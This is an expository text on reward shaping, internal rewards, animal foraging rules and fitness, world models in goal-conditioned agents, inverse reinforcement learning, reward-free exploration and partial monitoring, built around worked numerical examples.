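[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and the sum collapses like a telescope. After T steps, all that remains is

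γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is less than 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). This depends on where the agent started, not on what it did, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that individual moves around a loop can still earn positive bonuses, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

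Tasks that end need an extra condition, because the term for the final state may not be zero. Suppose an agent can leave a building by a door worth 1 or a door worth 0, and the designer gives the door worth 1 a potential of 0 and the door worth 0 a potential of 5. Without discounting, the agent gets more total reward, including the shaping term, by leaving through the door worth 0. According to Bahrpeyma, the usual remedy is to set the potential to zero in every state where the task can end.

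Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that the potential-based form is necessary. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated machine learning, restates the result as saying that if a bonus does not have this form, then there are some transition probabilities and some reward for which no policy that is best with the bonus is also best without it. But the bonus may still be harmless in a particular task.

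Suppose the designer of the bicycle's reward adds 0.5 for each move forward and subtracts nothing for moves back. This bonus is not potential-based, because going forward and back earns 0.5. But the two moves also carry a total penalty of 2, so the agent still does best to ride straight to the goal. If the penalty were only 0.2 per move, the agent would gain 0.1 on every loop and could keep collecting reward without ever reaching the goal. A designer who knows the penalties can use the bonus safely in the first case, but one who knows nothing about the environment has to use a potential. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the result to some cases of partial knowledge, in which the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are.

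### Why a potential would not free the bird

A potential-based bonus, also called reward shaping, is meant to speed up learning. Ideally, Φ(s) would be the highest total reward obtainable from s onwards. An agent with that potential would need to look only one step ahead to find the best action. A poorly chosen potential can slow learning, but it cannot change which policy is best.

That guarantee doesn't help the bird that can't see the worm from afar. The bird plans without a depth limit in its own model, and a potential-based bonus telescopes in the model just as it does in the world. The plan that looked best without the bonus still looks best with it, so the bird goes back to the empty square. Singh and colleagues make the general point that preserving the best policy is of limited use if the agent's limitations prevent it from reaching that policy. The recency bonus works because it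 changes which behaviour earns the most reward.

Shaping can help some limited agents. If the bird plans only d steps ahead, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γ^d Φ(s_d) − Φ(s₀), and the first term depends on where the plan ends. A potential that rose as the bird approached the worm would therefore guide a bird that could not plan all the way there. But Sorg found that for some agents and environments, another reward does better than the best potential-based one.

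The shaping theorem is about the policy that an unlimited agent would find, and it holds in every environment that meets its conditions. The optimal reward problem is instead about what one particular agent does when given a certain reward. Its solution may depart from the designer's preferences, but is not guaranteed to work for any other agent. If the bird had the unbounded planner and kept the recency bonus, it could not eat more worms than it would with the designer's reward, and would probably eat fewer, because it would be better at collecting the bonus.

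Even a small change to the agent can matter. When Sorg made the fishing agent act at random more often, learning to fish became harder, and the best internal reward still favoured worms in longer runs. Changes to the environment may matter less if the agent's weakness stays the same. The dark-room bird performed just as well with a reward that Sorg and colleagues found for a different world, where a giant fan blew the bird away from the worm.

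### Who pays for the search

In the worm experiments, the designer finds the better reward by simulating runs, which can take a lot of computation. In another experiment, where an agent had to open boxes to find food, Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 rewards. Each lifetime lasted at least 10,000 steps, so testing every reward just once would have taken at least 540 million steps. The designer also needs a simulator accurate enough for the results to carry over, and a way to score every run by the original measure.

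The agent can do some of this work itself. Sorg developed an algorithm that adjusts the internal reward while the agent is working, using an amount of computation per step proportional to what the agent already uses. However, the agent performs worse early on, while the reward is still poor, and the algorithm needs the designer's scores throughout the agent's working life, whereas the mail sorter needed none once it was in service.

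Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, considers both arrangements. In one, an expert designs a reward that helps a learner find the best policy sooner, but the expert must already have that policy. The expert can also keep adapting the reward to the learner's current policy, which requires monitoring the learner throughout training. In the other, the agent designs its own reward from experience. Devidze notes that earlier methods of this kind work poorly when the original reward is very rare, because they can adjust the agent's own reward only after the agent has earned some of the original one.

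When reward design is automated, someone still has to check the result. Bahrpeyma reviews twelve families of methods that revise a reward or other guidance during training, including some that use large pretrained models. The shaping theorem does not cover program code that a model generates to replace the original reward, so any guarantee for such a reward needs its own proof. A potential that changes during learning can keep the guarantee, but only if the bonus for each move uses the old state's potential at the time the agent left it and the new state's potential at the time the agent reached it. Many learning programs store past moves and train on them again later. If such a program updates the potential for the new state but not for the old one, the potential terms no longer cancel.

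Researchers have made mistakes of this sort. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method, published in 2015, that was meant to convert any reward into a potential-based bonus. In 2022, other researchers showed that the conversion could change the best policy. Their alternative gradually reduces the bonus, so that by the end of training the agent learns from the original reward alone. This removes the risk of permanent distortion, but it would also remove the recency bonus from the bird, which needs it for as long as it hunts for worms.

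## Animals that follow rules of thumb and are judged by fitness

In the worm experiments, a designer compared rewards and kept the best one. Natural selection fits animals' behaviour to a standard without a designer. That standard is fitness, roughly the number of offspring an animal leaves. Fitness serves as the performance measure, although nobody chose it or has to measure it.

Selection works on inherited differences. Suppose some insects leave a feeding place after two minutes and others after four, and their offspring inherit the habit. Those that stay four minutes get a ninth more food, and the number of offspring is proportional to food. If the four-minute insects start as 1 percent of the population, they will outnumber the others after 44 generations. This happens without any insect comparing the two habits or counting its offspring.

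Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argue that biologists often confuse this process with the psychology of the animals it produces. Selection favours fitness, but that does not mean animals strive for it. In Tooby and Cosmides's account, an animal behaves adaptively today only because past selection shaped its mechanisms and present conditions resemble past ones in the ways that matter to those mechanisms. The usual shorthand is that animals execute adaptations and do not maximise fitness. Some of these mechanisms do pursue goals, but the goals are things like staying warm rather than having as many descendants as possible.

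The biologist Austin Hughes disagreed, arguing in 1987 that past advantages are a weak explanation of present behaviour and that biologists should explain common behaviours by what they contribute to fitness now. This approach has a practical advantage, because biologists can count offspring today but not in the distant past. But an animal's genes are fixed at conception, so its later offspring cannot explain why it has the mechanisms it has. Symons (1990) argues in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that calling a trait an adaptation already makes a claim about the past.

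### When to leave a patch

Foraging theory provides an exact example. An animal feeds in patches, and each patch yields less and less as the animal depletes it. Suppose that t minutes in a patch yield

g(t) = 10t/(t + 2)

units of food. That is 5 units after two minutes, 6.7 after four, and never more than 10. If the journey between patches takes T minutes, the animal's average rate of gain is g(t)/(t + T). In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov published the marginal value theorem, which states that this average is highest if the animal leaves when its current rate of gain in the patch has fallen to the average rate for the habitat, travel included. Here that means

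20/(t + 2)² = 10t/[(t + 2)(t + T)],

which simplifies to t² = 2T. The best stay is therefore the square root of 2T. If the journey takes 8 minutes, the animal should leave after 4.

Wajnberg (2006), in *Time allocation strategies in insect parasitoids*, notes that to follow the theorem literally, an insect would have to know the average rate it could achieve in the whole habitat, which is unlikely in nature. Biologists have therefore looked for simpler rules of thumb. Early proposals were that an animal leaves a patch after a fixed number of finds, after a fixed time, or after a fixed time without a find.

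In a habitat where every journey takes 8 minutes, the rule "leave after 4 minutes" is optimal. An animal needs a clock to follow it, but no information about food, journeys or offspring. The table shows what happens to an animal with this rule when the travel time changes.

| Travel time (minutes) | Best stay (minutes) | Best rate (units per minute) | Rate with the 4-minute rule | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
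| 2 | 2 | 1.250 | 1.111 | 11% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.556 | 0.556 | none |
| 18 | 6 | 0.313 | 0.303 | 3% |

The mail sorter lost points when the post office changed its scoring. The animals have a similar problem when their environment changes, even though the measure stays the same, because their rule does not respond to the change. Selection could eventually correct this in the population over generations, but not in any one animal. When journeys take 2 minutes, animals that stay for 2 minutes gain 12.5 percent more food than those that stay for 4, so the shorter stay would spread if some animals still inherited it.

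A fixed time also does badly when patches differ. Suppose the journey takes 8 minutes again, but half the patches yield 16t/(t + 2) and the other half 4t/(t + 2). The best policy is to stay 5.4 minutes in a rich patch and 1.7 in a poor one, and the 4-minute rule yields 5 percent less. An animal that could tell the patches apart on arrival, perhaps by scent, could avoid most of this loss.

### A wasp that turns back at the edge

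Waage (1977), in *Behavioural Aspects of Foraging in the Parasitoid Nemeritis canescens*, investigated the rule a real insect uses. *Nemeritis*, now called *Venturia canescens*, is a wasp that lays its eggs in moth larvae hidden in stored grain or fruit. Each young wasp needs one larva to feed on, so a female's fitness depends closely on how quickly she finds larvae. The larvae leave a scented secretion where they feed, and the wasp treats an area with this scent as a patch.

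Waage put wasps in a chamber with a mesh floor and raised a scented screen to about a millimetre beneath it. The wasps slowed down and probed the floor. When Waage lowered the screen, they sped up and turned through an average of 157 degrees within the first centimetre. At the edge of a real patch, this turn takes the wasp back inside, and the wasp leaves when it stops making the turn.

To find out what delays a wasp's departure from a patch, Waage kept 1, 5 or 10 larvae on a patch for 15 hours, removed them, and watched 12 wasps on each kind of patch. On average, the wasps stayed about 9, 14 and 40 minutes before leaving for at least a minute. They stayed longest where the scent was strongest, even though no patch had any larvae left. According to *Cognitive adaptation in asexual and sexual wasps living in contrasted environments*, a wasp does not try to lay eggs when the scent is missing,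 even if larvae are present.

Laying an egg also prolonged the stay. Wasps that laid one egg on arrival stayed about 28 minutes on a five-larva patch, compared with 14 for those that laid none. When Waage took away the scent straight after an egg, the wasps did not search any longer than they did without one, though this test used only six wasps. Waage concluded that an egg slows the fading of the response to the edge. Waage's model of the rule is

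r = aP + (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ) − bt.

Here r is the wasp's responsiveness to the edge, P is the strength of the scent, and t is the time since the wasp arrived. The constant a sets the effect of the scent, and b sets how fast r declines. Each egg raises r by I, which is smaller if the previous egg was very recent. The wasp leaves when r falls to a fixed threshold.

The evidence for the part about recent eggs is weak. Wasps that laid five eggs over 15 minutes stayed about 35 minutes, and wasps that laid five in quick succession stayed about 23. But when Waage counted a wasp as gone after 14 seconds of walking or flying outside the patch, the difference almost disappeared.

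The model has no term for the length of journeys, the average rate elsewhere or the number of offspring, but its wasps still stay longer in richer patches, as the marginal value theorem requires. Hubbard and Cook, in *Optimal foraging by parasitoid wasps*, found that the time such wasps spent in each patch agreed fairly well with an optimal foraging model.

Later experiments complicated Waage's account. Wajnberg lists two studies of the same species from the 1990s in which each egg laid made the wasp more likely to leave, and one from 2006 in which eggs had no effect. Staying or leaving can be adaptive, depending on how the larvae are distributed. If some patches hold many larvae and others few, finding one suggests that the patch holds more, so the wasp does better to stay. If all patches hold about the same number, each find means that one fewer is left, so the wasp does better to leave.

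Waage had already doubted that the laboratory wasps were typical. Their culture was at least several years old and may have partly descended from wasps that other researchers used in the 1930s. Wild wasps probably hunt in small patches on fallen fruit, so it was unclear which environment the observed behaviour suited. The model also gives every wasp in the same situation the same departure time, whereas real wasps vary. Later researchers therefore estimated how each event changes a wasp's chance of leaving from moment to moment. These corrections concern how the wasp responds to an egg, but in every version it responds to scent, eggs and time, not to a count of its descendants.

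### Beetles on beer bottles

An evolutionary trap is a situation in which a cue that used to guide an animal well now misleads it because the environment has changed. The entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw one in September 1981 at Dongara in Western Australia, where male jewel beetles were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The males fly one or two metres above the ground in search of females, which are large, glossy, golden-brown and flightless (Crew, *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle*).

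They then set out four bottles on open ground. KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) quotes their report that two attracted beetles within 30 minutes. Six males mounted the bottles, and none left unless the researchers removed it. Another male stayed on its bottle while ants bit its genitals. The trial was small and does not show how many offspring the males lost.

A beetle that wanted offspring could still mistake a bottle for a female, so the mistake does not by itself show that beetles have no representation of fitness. The males' staying on the bottles despite failing to mate is more telling. But even a beetle that did represent fitness would have trouble judging its behaviour by it, because eggs hatch later and somewhere else. Information about fitness arrives too late to correct the behaviour that produced it, so any correction within an animal's lifetime has to rely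 on an earlier sign.

Waage's wasps had such a safeguard. Their response to the edge faded, so they typically left even the most strongly scented empty patch after about 40 minutes. This limited the loss without any representation of fitness. The male beetles seem to have had no similar limit, perhaps because their ancestors rarely met anything that looked like a female but never moved.

### Which quantity animals appear to maximise

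Offspring are only part of the standard, because an animal can also pass on its genes by helping relatives who share them. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton defined inclusive fitness to cover both. It counts the offspring an individual would have without its neighbours' help or harm, plus the effects of its own behaviour on its neighbours' offspring, each weighted by relatedness, r, which is one half for full siblings. Selection favours helping if rb > c, where b is the number of extra offspring the relative has and c is the number the helper gives up. For example, selection favours giving up one offspring so that a full sibling can have three more, because half of three is more than one.

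Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, defend the view that natural selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximising their inclusive fitness. They accept the critics' technical point that other quantities, such as the number of offspring, accurately predict changes in gene frequencies in a wider range of models. They reply that inclusive fitness is a good approximation, and that studying social behaviour would be more or less impossible without it.

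*Social evolution and the individual as maximising* (Paternotte, 2020) separates the claim that selection maximises something from the claim that it produces individuals who act as if they were maximising something. The first can be true without the second. Suppose individuals with two copies of gene A have a fitness of 0.9, those with two copies of gene B have 0.2, and those with one of each have 1. Under random mating, selection raises average fitness to the highest level the genes allow, about 0.91. At that point, about 80 percent of individuals still lack the best combination, because parents who have it do not reliably have children who do.

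Critics also dispute whether inclusive fitness is the right quantity. In *Fitness as the organismal performance measure guiding adaptive evolution*, Fromhage, Jennions and colleagues (2024) look for a concept of fitness for judging improvements in an organism's design. Fromhage and Jennions favour "folk inclusive fitness", which counts all of an individual's own offspring, including those produced with others' help, as well as its effects on relatives. They point to termite queens, which cannot reproduce without workers. Excluding offspring produced with help seems to reduce a queen's fitness to zero, which makes it hard to explain why any termite should become a queen.

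Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply that Hamilton's definition excludes only how an individual's neighbours differ from the population average, so it still counts the ordinary help that queens receive. A queen who swapped places with a worker would lose her f offspring and gain only rf through the worker, so it is better to be the queen.

Wild and West also argue that selection can maximise a quantity only if the organism controls it and selection favours the genes that increase it. They conclude that folk inclusive fitness meets neither condition, because it includes help that depends on others and counts the same help twice, once for the giver and once for the receiver. Suppose siblings help one another, and each act of help adds b = 1.5 to the receiver's fitness and takes c = 1 from the giver's. Double counting gives a net benefit of b − c = 0.5,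 but the correct figure is b/2 − c = −0.25, so selection works against helping. Fromhage and Jennions recognise this problem and compare each individual's outcome with what would have happened if it alone had not acted. According to Wild and West, the corrected predictions match those of ordinary inclusive fitness, so the practical disagreement is smaller than it first appears.

Neither side needs to suppose that a termite calculates relatedness. An "as if" description can be correct about what an animal does in some environments and useful for predicting what it will do in similar ones. But it doesn't specify how the animal does it, so it doesn't establish what the animal would do in different environments. An animal that always stays 4 minutes and one that measures its journey time, T, and stays for the square root of 2T minutes behave identically when every journey takes 8 minutes. Both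 act as if they were maximising their rate of gain. If journeys shorten to 2 minutes, the second animal adjusts, while the first animal's rate of gain is 11 percent below the maximum.

Researchers have run tests like this on parasitoid wasps by confining them between patches to imitate longer journeys. Wajnberg reports that in all but one of the species tested, the wasps stayed longer in the next patch after a longer wait, as the theorem predicts. These wasps do not follow a fixed-time rule, but a wasp can respond to a delay without representing fitness.

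## An agent that is given a new goal with each task

The mail sorter and the wasp are each judged by one fixed measure, so a designer or natural selection can fit a rule to it in advance. A robot that takes orders is judged by a measure that is set with each task, so its designer cannot build that measure in. Its user may want a door open today and shut tomorrow, and no single policy is best for both.

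In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if such an agent does well enough at a wide enough range of goals, its policy encodes an accurate model of how the environment responds to its actions.

### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. These transition probabilities stay fixed over time, and a world model here is a set of estimates of them.

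The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes the history and a goal and returns an action. The simplest goals require a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. A user can combine such goals in a sequence or offer them as alternatives, as in "repair the machine or find an engineer". The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

The performance measure is 1 if the agent achieves the goal and 0 if it does not, so the expected score is the probability of success. The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best agent achieves a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 achieves it with probability at least 0.72.

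Suppose a deterministic agent has a failure rate of at most δ on every goal of depth up to n, where n is greater than 1. Then an observer who can ask what the agent would do for each goal can calculate an estimate P̂ of any transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.5/45), or about 0.105, at depth 51 and √(0.5/180), or about 0.053, at depth 201. With δ = 0.9, the bound is 0.158 at depth 201 and 0.05 at depth 2,001, so even a very unreliable agent must encode a good model if its goals are deep enough.

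The bound is weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001 and δ is 0.1, the possible error at depth 201 is about 0.003, three times the probability, so the agent may have no information that the event can happen.

### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose that pushing a sticky door opens it with probability 0.3, and that a robot can always shut the door and try again. An observer who does not know the probability gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can beep and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times, or it can flash a light and then push ten times, succeeding if the door opens more than k times. The robot cannot influence how often the door opens, so the best it can do is pick the likelier alternative, and its first action shows which one it has picked.

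| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Flash |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Flash |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Flash |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Beep |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Beep |

An optimal robot switches from flashing to beeping at k = 3, and dividing by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.3. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same point. At k = 2, for example, beeping would succeed with probability 0.38, but the robot needs at least 0.9 × 0.62, or 0.56. With a failure rate of 0.5, both flashing and beeping are good enough at k = 2 and k = 3, so the first beep may come at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate may be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

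More pushes give a more precise estimate. Each push adds two subgoals, one for pushing the shut door and one for the outcome, and the opening beep or flash adds one more to the total. A goal of depth 51 allows 25 pushes, and one of depth 201 allows 100. The robot does not have to make these pushes, because the observer needs only its first action for each goal. The observer recovers the whole model by repeating the questions for every state, action and outcome.

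The method depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next state needs no world model. Any choices it makes would also be optimal in a world where all actions had the same effects, whatever the probabilities of those effects. Its choices show that the action it picks makes the outcome at least as likely as any other action would, but not how likely the outcome is.

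### An experiment with imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents at each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random action. The procedure had access only to the agents' policies. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
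|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee for that agent. The recovered models were still fairly accurate when the agents had enough experience. Increasing goal depth beyond 50 helped little, probably because the remaining error came from what the agents had learned.

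These agents planned with explicit world models, so the experiment shows that the procedure can extract a model the agent already has. The claim that an agent built without a world model must also encode one rests on the proof.

### Competence on some goals only

The theorem makes the strong assumption that one failure rate holds for every goal up to depth n. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for deterministic agents that respond only to the goal and the current state, no failure rate below 1 can hold at every depth unless the agent is optimal. Small shortcomings multiply over successive subgoals, so an agent that is 99 percent as likely as the best one to achieve each subgoal is 37 percent as likely to achieve a hundred in a row, and less than 1 percent as likely to achieve five hundred.

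Lu and Wu's group therefore ask only for competence on goals that isolate one transition, such as the door opening. Their either-or goals offer exactly r openings or exactly r + 1. If the agent's failure rate on a set of these goals is at most δ, and δ is below 0.5, the error for that transition is at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ),

where n is the number of trials in their procedure. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 100 trials, this gives about 0.037, compared with 0.053 from the original theorem. However, the second term does not shrink as trials increase, so with more than about 250 trials the original bound is tighter.

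The agent may know nothing about the rest of the environment. Lu and colleagues tested this in a 625-cell maze. The agent consistently took near-optimal routes when they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed their test. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it, the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

To decide whether a transition passes their test, the examiner must already know the true transition probability or have a good estimate of it. The test is therefore useful for auditing an agent, but not for learning about an unfamiliar environment from one. Lu and colleagues also show that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, someone can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as good. An observer who assumed that the agent was competent, without testing it, could accept that false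 model.

Cifuentes (2026) shows in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that agents that randomise also encode a world model, provided their failure rate is below one half. The method fails at one half, because a robot that tossed a fair coin to choose between beeping and flashing would achieve at least half the best possible success rate on every either-or goal, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes also shows that deterministic agents need only be competent at goals that offer two sequences to choose from, such as "the door opens on all of r pushes, or stays shut on all of s pushes". There are far fewer of these goals, and the error falls faster with depth.

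### Inferring the goal from behaviour

Richens and colleagues relate their theorem to two older problems. Planning starts from a world model and a goal and finds a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and a world model and looks for the goal. Their theorem starts from a policy and its goals and recovers the world model. Any two of the three constrain the third but do not always determine it, and the goal is especially hard to infer.

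Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which rewards are compatible with an observed policy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result, a policy π is optimal for a list of state rewards R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here P_π and P_a are tables of transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the total discounted reward the policy earns from each state. The condition therefore means the agent would never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it, as do any positive multiple of a solution and the sum of any two solutions.

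These solutions can lead to different behavior when the environment changes. Suppose a robot lives in three rooms in a row, A, B and C, and always goes to C and stays there. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is the best policy if each step in A, B and C earns 0, 0.5 and 1. It is also the best policy if the rewards are 0.5, 0 and 1, so someone who watched the robot forever could not tell which rewards it had. But if somebody locked C while the robot was elsewhere, it would settle in B under the first set of rewards and in A under the second.

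More data from the same environment does not help an observer identify the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives a numerical example in which the observer knows both the optimal policy and the transition probabilities. The inferred reward is wrong, even though it leads to almost the same policy as the true reward.

Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguities that an experimenter can remove from those that nobody can. An experimenter who can change the environment, as a psychologist can move a mouse from one maze to another, could settle the question about the robot by locking C. Amin and Singh show that a few well-chosen environments can be enough. The experimenter still can't determine the scale of the rewards or detect a constant added to all of them, but neither affects behaviour in any environment. No experiment can rule out an agent that is indifferent to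 everything and happened to behave this way.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) argues that whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to use the inferred reward for. Either reward is good enough for someone who only wants the robot to behave well in the same three rooms, but someone who wants to predict what it will do when C is locked needs to know which reward is correct.

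An observer who identified an agent's reward exactly might still not have found its designer's measure, as the example of the worm-hunting bird showed. Someone watching a robot that takes orders has to infer its goal from its movements unless they hear the order.

### Exploring before there is a reward

If competence at many goals requires a world model, an agent could learn the model first and receive its goal later. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives practical reasons for doing so. An engineer may want one robot arm to perform dozens of tasks without exploring again for each, and medical researchers may want to reanalyse a trial for an outcome they had not specified when they designed the trial.

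*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) made this precise. The agent first explores without reward for a number of episodes, each H steps long. After exploration ends, someone supplies a reward between 0 and 1 for each step. The agent must then find a good policy from the data it already has.

For each state and time step, the algorithm sets a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that time and 0 otherwise. It thereby learns to reach every state it can reach reasonably often. It then picks at random among the policies it has learned, follows them to collect data, and estimates the transition probabilities by counting. When the real reward arrives, any standard planning method can use these estimates. The agent can ignore states that are very hard to reach. If no policy reaches a state with a probability above one in a million,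 mistakes about what happens there can hardly affect the average score.

With high probability, the resulting policy scores within a chosen margin ε of the best possible one. This guarantee holds for any number of rewards using the same data, even if an adversary chooses each reward after seeing how the agent did on the earlier ones.

An agent that doesn't know its reward in advance has to explore more. With S states and A actions, Jin and colleagues' algorithm needs roughly H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, and they prove that any method needs at least about H²S²A/ε². For a reward known in advance, about H²SA/ε² is enough, so not knowing the reward multiplies the number of episodes needed by about S. With a known reward, the agent needs to learn only how good the next state will be on average after each action. An unknown reward could depend on any of the S possible next states, so the agent has to learn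 the probability of each.

Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, determined how many episodes of exploration an agent needs, up to logarithmic factors, when transition probabilities can change from step to step within an episode. The number is H³S²A/ε² for S states, A actions, H steps per episode and a margin of ε. With 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives 200 million episodes, before constants and logarithmic factors. If the agent knows that the reward will come from a fairly small list, S² becomes S and the figure drops to 10 million. Partial information about the measure therefore reduces the exploration needed, even when the agent does not know which reward on the list it will get.

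### Whether a recoverable model is a represented one

The reward-free explorer represents its world, because it stores a table of estimated probabilities. But Richens and colleagues note that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. An agent that looked up its actions in a table with an entry for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem without calculating any probabilities.

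There is still good reason to say the information is in the agent. The recovery procedure is the same for every agent and environment that meets the conditions, and its only input is the policy, so the figure of 0.3 for the door must come from the robot. By contrast, Richens and colleagues point out that Savage's theorem can let an observer attribute beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts purely at random. Those beliefs may have nothing to do with the real environment.

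Cifuentes describes a case that makes it harder to equate this information with understanding. Every state looks the same to the agent, but its goals still concern the hidden states, and the theorem still holds. Under the best policy for the either-or goals, the agent makes an informed first choice and then moves at random, and it may achieve its goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent could observe, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world.

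A stricter test is to change something inside the agent and see whether its behaviour changes as though the world were different. Researchers who study how neural networks work internally use such tests. A robot that plans from a stored probability would pass. If someone raised the stored figure for the door from 0.3 to 0.6, the robot would start beeping at k = 6 instead of k = 3, and its choices for other goals involving the door would shift to match. Changing one entry in the enormous table would change only one choice.

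Even if we count an agent as representing anything an observer can recover from its policy, the case that it represents the measure is weaker than the case that it represents a world model. An observer could not recover the vacuum cleaner's measure, for example. The door robot is equally good at keeping the number of openings low and at keeping it high, so an observer cannot infer a preference between them from its policy. If we say that the robot serves a single fixed measure, which awards a point whenever it carries out its order, that measure favours neither an open door nor a shut one. The robot must be able to distinguish the orders and connect each of them to the states it describes, but the user chooses which order to give.

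## A learner that cannot see its score

A robot that takes orders can usually see whether it has carried them out. Other agents know exactly how they will be scored but cannot see the score. For example, an apple inspector may know what it costs the packing house to ship a rotten apple but never find out which shipped apples were rotten.

Partial monitoring is the theory of repeated choice when the learner cannot see its score. In each of n rounds, the learner chooses an action and an outcome occurs, such as the apple being rotten. The action and outcome together determine a loss and a signal, but the learner receives only the signal. It has two tables in advance, one listing the loss for every combination of action and outcome and the other listing the signal. If the performance measure, U, is the negative of the total loss, the learner knows the function U but not the outcomes it needs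 to calculate the value of U.

A learner's score in this theory is its regret, defined here as its total loss minus the total loss from repeating the best single action in every round. This is a modest standard. If half of 1,000 apples are rotten, an inspector who ships all of them makes 500 mistakes but has no regret, because discarding them all would also have made 500 mistakes. However, regret guarantees must hold for every sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an adversary who knows the learner's method but not its random choices. The minimax regret of a game is the smallest expected regret that a learner can guarantee.

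### Four versions of the inspector's job

The inspector ships or discards each apple. The penalty is 1 for shipping a rotten apple or discarding a sound one, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the buyer makes cider and does not mind rot, so there is no penalty for shipping a rotten apple either. Shipping is then never worse than discarding. An inspector who ships everything has no regret and needs no feedback, so the game is trivial.

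Suppose the losses are the original ones, but the inspector cuts open each discarded apple and sees whether it was rotten. The inspector learns nothing about the apples that go out. In *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011) classify this game, known as apple tasting, as easy and prove that its minimax regret grows as √n, up to logarithmic factors.

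Now suppose the inspector discards apples unopened, but can send an apple to a laboratory instead. The laboratory reports the apple's quality, and the loss is 1 whatever the quality. This game is hard, and its regret grows as n^(2/3). A spam filter that can request the correct label from its user, with the same loss as a mistake, faces the same problem.

Without the laboratory, the inspector never learns the quality of any apple. Suppose every apple is rotten in one sequence and sound in another. The inspector receives the same signals in both, and so ships the same number on average, say m. The expected loss is m in the first sequence and n − m in the second, so it is at least n/2 in one of them. The best single action loses nothing in either, so the regret grows in proportion to n in the worst case, and no strategy can guarantee less regret than tossing a coin for each apple.

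### The price of information

A rough calculation explains why the easy and hard versions have different rates. Suppose a fixed share of apples is rotten and one of the two actions is better than the other by Δ per apple on average. To detect that difference, the inspector has to see the quality of about 1/Δ² apples.

In the easy version, the inspector sees an apple's quality by discarding it. If discarding is the worse action, each discard loses only Δ, and the inspector needs about 1/Δ² discards to find out which action is better, so the total loss from finding out is at most about Δ × 1/Δ², or 1/Δ. An inspector who never finds out loses at most nΔ. Both bounds equal √n when Δ is 1/√n.

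In the hard version, detecting a small difference Δ adds a lot to the regret. When about half the apples are rotten, shipping and discarding each lose about 1/2 per apple, and a test loses 1. Each test therefore loses an extra 1/2, however small Δ is. Ignoring constants, the tests needed to detect the difference add 1/Δ² to the regret, while never detecting it adds nΔ. These are equal when Δ is n^(−1/3), which gives a regret of n^(2/3). With a million apples, the worst difference is about 0.01 per apple, and it takes about 10,000 tests to detect.

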